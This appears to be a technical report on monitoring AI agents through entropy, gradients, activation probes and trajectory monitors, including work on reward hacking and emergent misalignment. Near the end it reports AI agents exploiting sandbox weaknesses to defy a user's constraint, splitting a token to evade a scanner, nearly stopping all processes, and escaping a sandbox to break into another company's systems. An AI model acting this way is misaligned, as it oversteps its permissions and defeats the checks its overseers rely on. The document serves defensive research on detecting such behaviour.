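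An action is viable if the agent can still avoid failure forever after taking it. In a state with $m$ viable actions, a policy that takes only those actions has an entropy of at most $\ln m$. On a grid with four moves, a square beside a cliff has three viable moves, which limits the entropy to 1.10 nats, while the limit on an open square is 1.39. Because the agent is also rewarded for entropy at every future step, it tends to avoid squares that lead towards the cliff. A higher temperature makes it stay further from the cliff and take longer to reach its goal.

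The agent learns from the penalty which actions to exclude. Massiani and colleagues prove that, for any temperature and any $\delta > 0$, there is a finite penalty above which the optimal policy gives each non-viable action a probability of at most $\delta$. With a large enough penalty, an agent that always takes that policy's most likely action never fails. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, an environment without randomness, and training that finds the optimal policy.

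The random policy itself can never be perfectly safe, because the entropy term gives every action some probability. At $\delta = 0.001$, an agent that faces one fatal action at each of 1,000 steps could still fail in 63% of runs. Raising the temperature $\alpha$ for more robustness also requires a larger penalty, because it makes the optimal policy more likely to choose worse actions. Under that policy, the worse of two actions is $e^{-\Delta/\alpha}$ times as likely as the better one, where $\Delta$ is the difference in their long-run value. With $\Delta = 10$, this ratio is about 0.00005 at $\alpha = 1$ but 0.14 at $\alpha = 5$. If the failure signal arrives only when the agent fails, the necessary penalty can grow exponentially with the number of steps between the last chance to escape and the failure.

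Massiani and colleagues base their claim about robustness on experiments. They trained agents without disturbances in two simulators, then tested them for 100 episodes per setting, adding random noise to each agent's most likely actions. In the first simulator, a pendulum earned reward for leaning towards 40 degrees and failed beyond 90. Agents trained at higher temperatures stayed closer to upright and withstood much stronger noise. In the second simulator, a one-legged hopping robot also became more robust, but it moved more slowly and in some cases learned to stand still. They leave to future work a proof of how much noise such a policy can tolerate.

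In these experiments, entropy is part of the training objective, and the safety comes from combining it with a correct failure signal. Without the penalty for failure, stepping off the cliff is another option that adds to the agent's entropy. A high entropy reading from a trained policy therefore doesn't show that the agent is a safe distance from failure unless the policy is already known to avoid non-viable actions.

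Applying the method to the file-sending agent would require a reliable leak detector during training, to supply the penalty, and a different way of counting options. On the grid, each additional viable move is another way to stay clear of the cliff. For a language model, most of the entropy comes from interchangeable words, so an agent could earn the bonus by varying its phrasing while remaining one tool call away from a leak. Entropy over the effects of tool calls would be closer to what Massiani and colleagues measured, but someone would first have to decide which effects count as different.

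## Gradient measures during training and at inference

Entropy and divergence are calculated directly from the agent's probabilities. A gradient measures how one number would change if others changed slightly. Three different quantities used in monitoring are called gradients.

| Gradient | What it measures | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss over a batch | How the average loss on a batch of examples changes with each parameter of the network | None, because training needs it for every update |
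| Loss on one response | How the probability of that response changes with each parameter | A forward and a backward pass per response |
| Output with respect to input | How a score changes with each number in the input | A forward and a backward pass per input, and more for a guarantee |

A forward pass computes the network's output, and a backward pass works back from that output to compute the derivatives. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) puts the computation needed for a backward pass at about twice that of a forward pass. Computing any gradient in the table requires access to the network's weights, so a company that rents a model over the internet cannot do it.

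### Norm, clipping and spikes

For a batch of $B$ examples with losses $\ell_i$, the training gradient and its norm are

$$g = \frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\nabla_\theta\,\ell_i(\theta) \qquad \|g\| = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j g_j^2}$$

where $\theta$ is the vector of parameters. An unusually large gradient can move the parameters so far in one update that it undoes earlier learning. Training software therefore often clips the gradient, multiplying it by $\min(1, c/\|g\|)$ for a chosen limit $c$. With $c = 1$, the gradient $(3, 4)$, whose norm is 5, becomes $(0.6, 0.8)$. Since clipping needs the norm anyway, logging it costs nothing. The log should hold the value from before clipping, because afterwards every spike reads as $c$.

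Clipping gradients to a maximum norm $c$ is a runtime constraint. Under plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, it guarantees that $K$ updates move the parameters by at most $K\eta c$. This guarantee does not hold for optimisers such as Adam, which divide each component of the gradient by a running measure of its recent size and so largely cancel a uniform rescaling. Even where the guarantee holds, it limits only how far the parameters move, not the probability of harm.

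A spike in the gradient norm can come from an odd batch, a learning rate that is too high, a change of dataset or a software fault. A low norm does not rule out a problem. Two examples with gradients $(3, 0)$ and $(-3, 0)$ average to zero, although each alone would change the network a good deal. If an agent already leaks a file in every run and earns full reward for it, training has almost nothing left to change, so the gradient is close to zero.

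### A peak before emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) sometimes changes a model far more broadly than the data would suggest. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave malicious advice and acted deceptively on subjects unrelated to programming, while models fine-tuned on secure code did not. Testing for this effect, known as emergent misalignment, requires generating and grading hundreds of answers at each checkpoint (a saved copy of the network). A warning based on the gradient norm would not require generating or grading any answers.

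The evidence for such a warning comes from fine-tuning with LoRA adapters. An adapter leaves a weight matrix frozen and trains a correction to it, which is the product of two thin matrices. In the smallest kind, a rank-1 adapter, these are a single column and a single row. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (Truong, 2026) summarises two studies from 2025. Turner and colleagues found, in models of several families and sizes, that rank-1 adapters learn the direction for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps. Arnold and Lörch found that behaviour changes "substantially later" than the gradient norm peaks. Truong doesn't report the lag in steps or the number of runs behind it, so his summary does not show how much time a developer would have to react. He conjectures, by analogy with another kind of transition in training, that the lag grows with the logarithm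 of a measure of the model's complexity.

A toy model shows how a peak could precede the change in behaviour. Let an adapter consist of two numbers, $a$ and $b$, that control the probability $\pi$ of one behaviour:

$$\pi = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,5-ab}}$$

1. Both numbers start near zero, so the behaviour has a probability of about 0.7%.
2. Fine-tuning on examples of the behaviour minimises $-\ln\pi$, whose gradient has norm $(1-\pi)\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$. This is small at first, because the derivative for each number is proportional to the other number.
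3. As $a$ and $b$ grow together, so does the norm. It peaks when $ab$ is about 3.3 and the behaviour's probability is only 15%.
4. The behaviour reaches a probability of 50% later, at $ab = 5$. The norm is already falling by then, because less remains to be learned.

The same calculation would apply if the behaviour were answering in French. A peak like this shows that an adapter is learning something new, so it would probably also appear in many harmless fine-tuning runs.

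Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, looked for the peak in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They trained the model on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. They found no clear peak in the gradient norm apart from one near step 200, which they call spurious. The norm also spiked at both changes of dataset, near steps 700 and 1,400. The first change was from risky to safe advice, so an alarm on the norm would have gone off just as training began to make the model safer.

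This refutation is weaker than it looks. The reported norms come from rank-32 adapters on many parts of the network, trained at half the learning rate of the rank-1 adapters. For the rank-1 adapters, Rao and colleagues tracked how sharply their direction turned. It turned suddenly near step 200 in the first phase but not in the later ones, and they saw no consistent match between the turning and misaligned behaviour. They also graded behaviour only at every 25th checkpoint, which is probably too coarse to reveal a short lag.

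The gradient norm was lower during training on safe advice, which Rao and colleagues take as a possible sign that the model resists misalignment. However, their safe answers were originally much longer than the risky ones, and averaging a loss over more tokens tends to shrink its gradient. When they matched the lengths, the very fast return to good behaviour they had first observed largely disappeared, so length may also explain the difference in norms.

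Neither Truong nor Rao and colleagues report how often the norm peaks in runs that stay aligned, so the peak remains an observed association with misalignment.

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) measured error rates for two other signals that take almost no compute: the training loss and the overall size of the adapter's correction. They fine-tuned four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on several datasets and graded every checkpoint, counting it as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. On 468 checkpoints from datasets not used for calibration, a detector based on the training loss missed 47.0% of the dangerous ones and flagged 15.9% of the safe ones. If 10 checkpoints in 1,000 were dangerous, it would raise about 5 correct alarms and 157 false ones. A detector based on the size of the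 correction did no better, missing 50.2% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagging 16.7% of the safe ones.

Measuring the size of the correction separately for each layer cut the misses to 17.1% and the false alarms to 10.8%. The correction is the accumulated result of the updates, so it is closely related to the gradient norm. Recording the norm for each layer might therefore also be more informative than recording a single figure, though Nghiem and colleagues did not test this. They did train each model separately on harmful and harmless answers to the same questions, in 24 runs altogether. Recording the gradient norm in runs paired like this would settle the false-alarm question by showing how often the norm peaks when nothing goes wrong.

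### The gradient of a single response

A batch average discards most of what distinguishes one example from another. The gradient for a single response $y$ to a prompt $x$,

$$g(x,y) = -\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y\mid x),$$

has a direction as well as a length. The direction shows which parameters would have to change, and in what proportions, to make that response more or less likely. Two responses about quite different subjects can have similar directions if learning them would change the network in similar ways. (Averaged over responses that the policy itself writes, the products $g\,g^\top$ form the Fisher matrix in the expansion of KL divergence.)

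TracIn (Pruthi et al., 2020) compares gradients to estimate how individual training examples affect a model's behaviour. *GradSafe* (2024) later used a similar comparison to detect unsafe prompts. It pairs each incoming prompt with a compliant reply and computes the gradient of the loss on a set of safety-critical parameters. Unsafe prompts produce consistent gradient patterns in these parameters because making the model comply would mean undoing its safety training. The detector compares the new gradient with those of a few known unsafe prompts using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. On XSTest, a collection of test prompts, it reached an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.936 with a safety-trained Llama 2 model, where 1 is a perfect score. With the same model before safety training, it reached 0.574. The detector therefore depends on the model's safety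 training, and fine-tuning that erodes the model's refusals may also weaken the detector.

*Gradient Co-occurrence Analysis for Detecting Unsafe Prompts in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that cosine similarity can mislead because it depends on the signs of the gradient's components. Its method ignores the signs and compares each prompt with both safe and unsafe examples.

Reddy and colleagues use gradients to study how training data affects safety. They took two models that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code and collected their harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They then measured how closely the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 matching secure code examples aligned with those of the harmful answers. A random insecure example aligned more closely than a random secure one 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, but only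 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model. Guessing would give 50% for either model. The method needs the misaligned model and its harmful answers, so this experiment explains a failure after it has happened.

The same measure can also filter data before training. Reddy and colleagues scored all 939,343 examples in a public training set by their similarity to unsafe responses and removed the top 20%. Training on the rest reduced the success rate of an automated attack by up to 22% across three model families. The attack searches for text that makes a model comply with harmful requests. The filter worked better than having a language model read and judge the examples. Reddy and colleagues also describe the opposite experiment, by He and colleagues (2024), in which fine-tuning on just 100 harmless-looking examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful ones raised the success rate of attacks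 to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. Both experiments changed the training data and observed the result, so they are better evidence than a correlation between gradients and harm.

### Gradient Fingerprint

A programming or mathematics agent can exploit a leaked answer and still write reasoning that looks sound. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, try to detect this from the gradient of the written reasoning. Their method, Gradient Fingerprint, processes a set of prompts and responses from one checkpoint in five steps.

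1. **Select layers.** Compare each layer's internal activations with those of the layer before by cosine similarity, and keep the five layers where the similarity is lowest. These layers change the representation most.
2. **Compute adapter gradients.** Attach LoRA adapters to those layers and differentiate the loss on the response with respect to the adapters' parameters only. The network's own weights stay frozen.
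3. **Project.** Multiply the gradient by a fixed random matrix to reduce it to 1,024 numbers, which approximately preserves the angles between gradients. Then scale the result to length 1. This is the fingerprint.
4. **Cluster.** Divide the fingerprints into two groups with k-means, an algorithm that places two centres so as to keep the squared distances from the points to their nearest centre small.
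5. **Label.** Take the 16 responses nearest each centre and have an expert judge whether they are hacks. Wang and colleagues use a strong language model as the expert. The group with the larger share of honest responses becomes the non-hacking cluster.

If $d_h$ and $d_n$ are a fingerprint's squared distances from the hacking and non-hacking centres, the score for hacking is

$$S = \frac{e^{-d_h}}{e^{-d_h}+e^{-d_n}}.$$

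A score above 0.5 means only that the response lies nearer the hacking centre. It is not a calibrated probability.

The scaling in step 3 deliberately removes the gradient's norm, so the method uses only the gradient's direction. This loses little information. At an early checkpoint of the mathematics model, the average norm was 0.23 for hacks and 0.24 for honest responses, and norms within each group varied by far more than this difference.

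Wang and colleagues tested it on three tasks. In the mathematics and code tasks, the prompt contained the correct answer in disguise, for example as a problem number. They counted a response as a hack if the model was right with this hint but wrong when they replaced it with a false one. The logic task used multiple-choice questions, which a model can get right by guessing, and a language model judged whether the reasoning supported the answer.

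The paper compares Gradient Fingerprint with two other detectors. The first is a language model that reads the reasoning and looks for signs of hacking. The second, TRACE, cuts the reasoning short at various points and forces an answer, on the theory that a model with a shortcut should need little reasoning. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of hacking cases caught.

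| Task | Gradient Fingerprint | TRACE | Language model reading the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | about 80% | about 60% | about 40% |
| Code | about 80% | about 60% | about 10% |
| Mathematics, training steps 5 to 15 | 67–77% | at most 53% | at most 43% |
| Mathematics, step 20 | 16% | – | – |

Clustering the same layers' activations without gradients gave 61–66% on the early mathematics checkpoints, so the backward pass seems to add information.

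These F1 scores can't be converted into miss and false-alarm rates, because they depend on which class counts as positive and how common it is. Wang and colleagues compare the lengths of 226 hacks and 32 honest responses from an early checkpoint of the logic model. On a test set with that balance, flagging every response would give an F1 score of 93% if hacks were the positive class. The lead over the other detectors is better evidence than the 80% score itself.

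The labels are also imperfect. In the code task, the expert found that nearly all the responses it inspected from the non-hacking cluster were honest, but only 55–59% of that cluster passed the test with the false hint, so about two in five were hacks. The clusters still differ clearly, since only 9–10% passed in the other one.

The collapse at step 20 of the mathematics run, when 92% of responses were hacks, matters more for safety. K-means tends to produce groups of similar size, so when nearly all responses are of one kind, it splits that kind in two. Wang and colleagues consider detection less useful at this stage because it is too late to intervene. That is true if a monitor has been running since the start. But the method also fails for someone inspecting a finished model that hacks almost all the time, which is when an alarm is most needed.

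### Filtering with the fingerprint

Wang and colleagues also used the score to choose training examples. They stopped reinforcement learning before hacking became dominant, sampled responses from that checkpoint and kept those with correct final answers. They then selected a subset with Gradient Fingerprint, with TRACE or at random, and trained the model to imitate the selected responses. This procedure is called rejection fine-tuning. The table shows accuracy on test questions. For mathematics and code, a response counts only if it stays correct under the false hint.

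| Training | Mathematics | Code | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hints available in training | 48.4% | 36.5% | – |
| Reinforcement learning continued with no filter | 5.7% | 16.2% | 44.3% |
| Checkpoint at which they stopped | 30.5% | 19.6% | 45.6% |
| Imitating a random selection | 32.0% | 15.9% | 48.3% |
| Imitating TRACE's selection | 35.0% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Imitating Gradient Fingerprint's selection | 37.1% | 23.3% | 53.5% |

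Most of the benefit in mathematics came from stopping early. The test sets contained 440, 271 and 230 questions, so the leads over TRACE of 2.1 points in mathematics and 3.1 in logic could easily be chance, while the 7.9-point lead in code probably isn't. In mathematics, the selected examples are clearer evidence for Gradient Fingerprint, since 88% of its selection passed the test with the false hint, compared with 71% of TRACE's. The experiment used the score to filter one set of samples, which puts much less pressure on a detector than repeatedly training against it would.

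### What a gradient per response costs

Reported compute requirements vary greatly. Reddy and colleagues processed their 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight H100 processors, or roughly 0.03 processor-seconds per example, by running the backward pass through only the last four blocks of the network and compressing each layer's gradient to 64 numbers. Two blocks gave noticeably worse results, and six or eight gave little improvement over four.

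Wang and colleagues report an average of 2.82 minutes per sample with five selected layers, 10.2 minutes with adapters on every layer and 120 minutes for all parameters. The first figure is more than 5,000 times the one Reddy and colleagues report. The difference in method can hardly explain such a large gap, so the ratios between the three settings are probably more reliable than the times themselves. Selecting layers made the calculation 3.6 times faster than using adapters on every layer and improved detection on the logic task.

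A monitor could compute a fingerprint of the file-sending agent's reasoning before each external transfer. It would need stored cluster centres from the same network, because a gradient depends on the parameters at which it is taken. Every model update would therefore require new clustering and labelling. Computing gradients also takes more memory than ordinary inference, because the software must keep intermediate activations for the backward pass.

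### Input gradients and a provable margin

The gradient of a score with respect to its input can support a proof. Suppose a detector gives each input $x$ a score $f(x)$ and allows the agent's action if the score is above zero. Suppose also that the score's slope never exceeds $L$, so that for any other input $x'$

$$|f(x') - f(x)| \le L\,\|x' - x\|.$$

The number $L$ is called a Lipschitz constant. If $f(x) = m > 0$, the score has to fall by at least $m$ before the decision changes, so no change to the input smaller than $m/L$ can flip it. With $m = 2$ and $L = 4$, even an attacker who knows the whole network cannot flip the decision with a change of length less than 0.5. If the detector compares two scores, each with slope at most 4, their difference can have a slope as large as 8, and with $m$ still 2 the guaranteed distance shrinks to 0.25.

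One backward pass gives the slope only at $x$, but the proof requires an upper limit on the slope everywhere within the distance it certifies. For example, a score of 2 with a slope of 1 at $x$ would suggest a safe distance of 2, but if the slope rises to 40 just beyond $x$, a change slightly larger than 0.05 could flip the decision.

The simplest way to find a limit is to go layer by layer. A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix $W$ can stretch a change by at most the spectral norm $\|W\|$, the largest factor by which the matrix lengthens any vector. Common activation functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, don't stretch changes at all. For a chain of $k$ such layers,

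$$L \le \|W_1\|\,\|W_2\|\cdots\|W_k\|.$$

With ten layers of norm 3, the limit is 59,049, and a margin of 2 guarantees a distance of only 0.00003. The true slope may be far smaller, because it reaches the limit only if the direction each layer stretches most feeds into the direction the next layer stretches most. For example, suppose one layer multiplies two inputs by 3 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 3. The product of the norms gives a limit of 9, but together the layers multiply both inputs by 0.3, so the limit is 30 times too large. In language models, attention layers multiply functions of the input together, so the slope has no maximum unless something keeps the inputs within a bounded range.

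Developers can train a network to keep its norms near 1, but this restricts what the network can distinguish. With $L = 1$, two inputs that are 0.1 apart cannot differ in score by more than 0.1, even if one is safe and the other is not.

Averaging over random noise gives a usable limit without any analysis of the layers. Let $f$ take values between 0 and 1, and define the smoothed score $h(x) = \mathbb{E}[f(x + \sigma z)]$, where $z$ is standard normal noise. The slope of $h$ in any direction $u$ of length 1 is

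$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x+\sigma z)\,(u\cdot z)\big] \;\le\; \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(u\cdot z,\,0)\big] = \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx \frac{0.4}{\sigma}.$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$, the slope is at most 0.8. If the smoothed score is 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5, the margin of 0.4 guarantees that the input is at least 0.5 away from any input that reaches the threshold. This calculation needs neither a gradient nor the weights, but it requires many evaluations of $f$ for each input. Because these evaluations only estimate the average, the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence. The detector must also give clear scores on noisy inputs.

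An attacker who plants an instruction in the file-sending agent's document has no reason to keep the change small. A language model turns each token into a vector, so replacing a token can't change the input by an arbitrarily small amount. If 20 replaced tokens each move their vector by a distance of 1, the whole input moves by $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5, which is nine times the guaranteed distance in the example. Inserting a sentence also shifts the position of every token after it. Many of the harms in question, such as leaking a file because training rewarded it, involve no disturbance of the input.

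Small disturbances matter more for a robot whose detector looks for people in its path. A certificate can prove that camera noise below a certain size won't change the detector's decision, but not that the decision is right. If the detector misses a person in the clean image by a wide margin, the certificate guarantees that it will also miss that person in every version with noise below that size.

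## Internal activations and the monitoring systems built on them

An activation probe is a small classifier that scores an agent's behaviour from the agent's activations, the numbers each layer of its network passes to the next while processing a token. The score might estimate whether the agent is about to leak a file. Unlike divergence and entropy, it can depend on what the text means. A probe needs no backward pass, because the network has already computed the activations by the time it picks a token.

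Activations may distinguish cases that look the same from outside. Wang and colleagues point out in their survey of reward hacking that a flawed reward can give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score. The computations that produced them may still differ, and a probe might detect the difference.

### Training a probe

To build a probe for leaks by the file-sending agent, developers could take four steps.

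1. Collect runs that end in a leak and runs that don't. Leaks are rare in ordinary use, so the developers will have to stage most of them, for example by instructing the agent to leak.
2. Run the network over each text and store one layer's activations at every token. Each token $t$ gives a vector $a_t$, often of several thousand numbers.
3. Fit a vector of weights $w$ and a constant $b$, which together give every token the score $s_t = w\cdot a_t + b$. The network's own parameters stay fixed.
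4. Choose a rule that pools the token scores into one score for the response, and a threshold for the alarm.

A common fitting method is logistic regression, which minimises

$$\sum_i \ln\left(1+e^{-z_i S_i}\right) + \lambda\|w\|^2$$

where $S_i$ is the score of example $i$, $z_i$ is $+1$ for a leak and $-1$ otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, a probe with thousands of weights and only a few hundred examples could fit accidental features of those examples.

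If the leaks are staged, so that every leak in the data follows an instruction to leak, a probe can learn to separate leaks from non-leaks perfectly by detecting the instruction. Deception probes have the same problem, since the easiest way to collect labelled lies is to tell a model to lie, but the lies that matter most for safety are the ones a model tells without being instructed to.

Published designs differ in what they feed the probe. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the AI company Anthropic trained a linear probe on the activations of all layers of its language model Claude Sonnet 4, joined into one vector. According to *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of january 2026* (2026), a digest of research papers, Google DeepMind's probes for its Gemini models use a single middle layer and classify only the input, while Anthropic's classify the input and the answer together.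 A probe on the input can catch a user's harmful request, but it has little chance of catching a leak that begins with the agent's own decision after a harmless request.

### Pooling and long texts

The pooling rule affects how well a probe works on long texts. Suppose each harmless token scores −1, each of the ten consecutive tokens in which the agent addresses a file to an outsider scores 5, and the alarm threshold is 0. The table compares three rules. The moving average starts at −1 and moves a tenth of the way towards each new score, and its highest value is compared with the threshold.

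| Pooling rule | Leak within 1,000 tokens | Leak within 100,000 tokens | One stray token at 5, no leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.94 | −1.00 | −0.99 |
| Maximum | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Moving average | 2.9 | 2.9 | −0.4 |

The mean misses the leak at both lengths, and the maximum raises an alarm for a single stray token. The moving average gets all three cases right, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses one of this type. But any rule that looks for a peak has more chances to raise a false alarm in a longer text. If a detector flags 1% of harmless 1,000-token texts, and its errors in successive 1,000-token stretches are independent, it will flag 63% of harmless 100,000-token texts.

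The difficulty also appears in practice. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in tests on requests for help with cyberattacks, existing probe designs perform poorly when inputs change from short to long. The tests also covered multi-turn conversations and adaptive red teaming, in which testers adjust their attacks to the defence. New probe architectures handled long inputs, but generalising broadly also required training on diverse data. The findings informed the probes Google now runs in Gemini.

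These results matter for agents because an agent's context fills up with documents, tool results and its own earlier steps. A probe trained on short chats would be applied to text that is both longer and different in kind from its training data.

### Why a probe costs so little

If one layer's activation vector has 8,192 numbers, a probe needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations to score a token. A separate monitoring model with 8 billion parameters needs about two operations per parameter for each token, or 16 billion, which is about a million times as many. Joining the vectors of 80 layers multiplies the probe's work by 80, but the monitoring model still needs about 12,000 times as many operations. The probe needs fewer because it reuses what the agent's network has already computed, whereas the monitoring model must process the whole text itself.

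*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's earlier system, used separate classifier models to block jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the protected model and increased refusals on a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38%.

The newer system runs the probe on every exchange and calls a small external classifier only when needed. On a dataset of exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the combination withstood attacks better than the small classifier alone and used a hundredth of the compute. If the classifier accounts for nearly all of that compute, the probe must pass on at most about 1% of exchanges. Kramár and colleagues also got the best accuracy with little compute by pairing probes with prompted classifiers, which are language models instructed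 to judge a text.

A language model combined with a simple probe can do better than the language model alone, probably because the two fail on different cases. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that a probe and an external classifier make more independent errors than two external classifiers do.

Suppose each detector misses 2% of attacks and flags 5% of harmless exchanges. If their errors are independent and the system blocks only what both flag, it catches 96% of attacks and blocks 0.25% of harmless exchanges. One detector alone would need a much stricter threshold to produce so few false alarms, and would usually miss more attacks than the pair does. If both detectors made identical errors, the second would add nothing.

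Probes share two limitations with gradient measures. A company that rents its agent has to rely on the provider to run them, and each fits only one version of the network. Because reinforcement learning changes the network, developers have to keep checking a probe against fresh labelled examples during training.

### What a detection rate means

A detection rate is informative only alongside a false alarm rate. Developers might score 2,000 harmless runs, set the threshold so that 20 of them exceed it, and count how many labelled leaks exceed it. If 190 of 200 do, the probe detects 95% of leaks at a false alarm rate of 1%. With so few leaks, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 2.4% and 9%. The measured miss rate holds for leaks that resemble those 200.

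Researchers often report a ranking score instead, which is the chance that a detector scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. This can make a detector look better than it would perform in use. If its scores for harmful and harmless cases are normally distributed with equal spread, a ranking score of 90% means it detects only 30% of harmful cases at a false alarm rate of 1%. A ranking score of 99% means it detects 83%. The share of alarms that are genuine also depends on how rare the harm is, which matters when choosing a threshold.

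*Constitutional Classifiers++* measures its probes by attack success rate, the share of attacks that get through. Its best linear probe came close to external classifiers, including one built on the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. Google tested its probes on offensive cyber activity, which the January digest calls the more difficult domain. Existing jailbreaks succeeded more than 1% of the time there against every method tested. Cyber requests may be harder to classify because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers. An average of 1% is also less reassuring when an attacker can try many jailbreaks and keep the one that works.

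The digest notes that both systems deal with misuse and neither addresses misalignment, such as a model that learns through reinforcement learning to evade a probe. Their error rates therefore shouldn't be applied to an agent that breaks rules on its own initiative. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that sells tools for examining neural networks, addresses a closer case. It reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and Goodfire has built probes to detect it in real time.

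### Why a probe does not establish a cause

A signal that accompanies reward hacking does not necessarily cause it, although Goodfire's title attributes knowledge to the models. A probe finds a direction in activation space that separates the labelled groups, and those groups may differ in many ways besides the named concept.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 if the agent is preparing to leak and 0 otherwise. The second is 2 if the document is confidential and 0 otherwise. If every leak in the training data involved a confidential document and every harmless run involved an ordinary one, the activations are $(1, 2)$ for leaks and $(0, 0)$ for harmless runs. The linear probe that separates the two groups by the widest margin has weights $(1, 2)$ and an alarm threshold of 2.5.

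| Case | Activation | $w \cdot a$ | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak of a confidential document | (1, 2) | 5 | yes |
| Harmless use of an ordinary document | (0, 0) | 0 | no |
| Harmless use of a confidential document | (0, 2) | 4 | yes |
| Leak of a document nobody marked confidential | (1, 0) | 1 | no |

The probe makes no errors on cases like its training cases but gets both new ones wrong. Its developers might well have named it a leak probe, although it mostly detects confidential documents. Adding the two new cases to the training data would fix this fault, but someone would have had to think of them first.

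Even a probe that passes such tests might read a by-product of the agent's decision. To test for a causal role, researchers can change the activation and watch the behaviour. One method removes the component along the probe's direction:

$$a' = a - \frac{w\cdot a}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

If leaks become rarer and the agent otherwise works normally, that is evidence that the direction contributes to leaking. If nothing changes, the concept may still play a role, because the network may hold the same information along another direction. Researchers can also add a multiple of $w$ and see whether leaks become more common. An increase would show that the direction can cause leaks, but not that it did so in the runs used to train the probe.

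The Jacobian lens, described in *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of may and june*, characterises an activation by its average causal effect on the model's outputs. Researchers compute how the final layer's activations respond to small changes in an earlier layer, averaged over later token positions in 1,000 prompts. This gives a vector for each word in the vocabulary at each layer, which measures how strongly an activation disposes the model to say that word eventually. Because the lens measures causal effects, it gives better evidence than a probe of what the network uses. However, the effects are averages, so any single run may differ, and a model disposed to say "leak" is not necessarily disposed to leak anything.

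A probe can warn of harm by reading a by-product rather than a cause, just as a falling barometer warns of storms. Its measured error rate holds as long as the by-product continues to accompany the harm. That link may break when the inputs change, or when training rewards the agent for behaviour that the probe doesn't flag.

### Measures that need no labels

A probe trained on labelled examples is limited to misconduct that someone has already seen or imagined. Other measures need no labels and track how activations change during reinforcement learning. Miao and colleagues proposed two such measures, the cluster separation index in 2024 and the energy loss of the final layer in 2025. In their survey, Wang and colleagues describe this kind of monitoring as tracking "latent structural invariances", or patterns in a network's internal representations that should persist through training.

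In general, separation measures how far apart the activations of old and new responses are, relative to the spread within each group. If the old responses centre on 0 along some direction, the new ones centre on 6 and both have a spread of 1, the groups are six spreads apart. A model that has begun to produce one peculiar kind of answer because its reward model scores it highly could cause such a gap. A harmless change could also cause one, as with a peak in the gradient norm, so developers still need labelled runs with reward hacking and with harmless changes to find out how often a gap indicates reward hacking.

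Summaries of energy loss differ about its direction. The size of a layer's input minus the size of its output rises when the output shrinks, but reversing the subtraction makes the value fall. An alarm set for the wrong direction would pass the runs it was meant to stop, so developers should take the formula and the sign from the original paper before they set a limit.

### Monitoring whole trajectories

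Some misconduct happens over many steps that each look acceptable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes two cases from internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods. In one, a user told the model to post its results only on Slack, but the public benchmark it was working on had instructions to post them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and posted the results on GitHub.

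In the other case, a scanner blocked the model because it detected an authentication token, a string that works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them when the program ran, so the scanner never processed the whole string. A guard that checks one action at a time has the same weakness as the local checks that Pandey and colleagues tested on combinations of permitted steps.

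OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the trajectory as it develops. The monitor checks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary, and it can pause the session and alert the user. The user can resume the work if it was a false alarm.

To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. OpenAI reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions and missed only low-severity ones. One of the missed actions was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop if it had not timed out. Judging such an action by its outcome understates its severity.

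The test is weak evidence about future failures. OpenAI gives no counts and no false alarm rate, and it had studied these failures before it designed the safeguards. The replayed runs could also differ from the originals, because the model acts partly at random and OpenAI could not reconstruct the environments perfectly. A better test would use failures the designers had not seen.

### OpenAI's system of August 2026

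In July, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour in those evaluations, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), so a better detector would have made no difference.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the expanded system that followed. Activation classifiers run on every token a model samples and pass possible problems to automated investigators. The investigators use progressively more compute and examine tool actions, the available reasoning and the full sequence of events. They check for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

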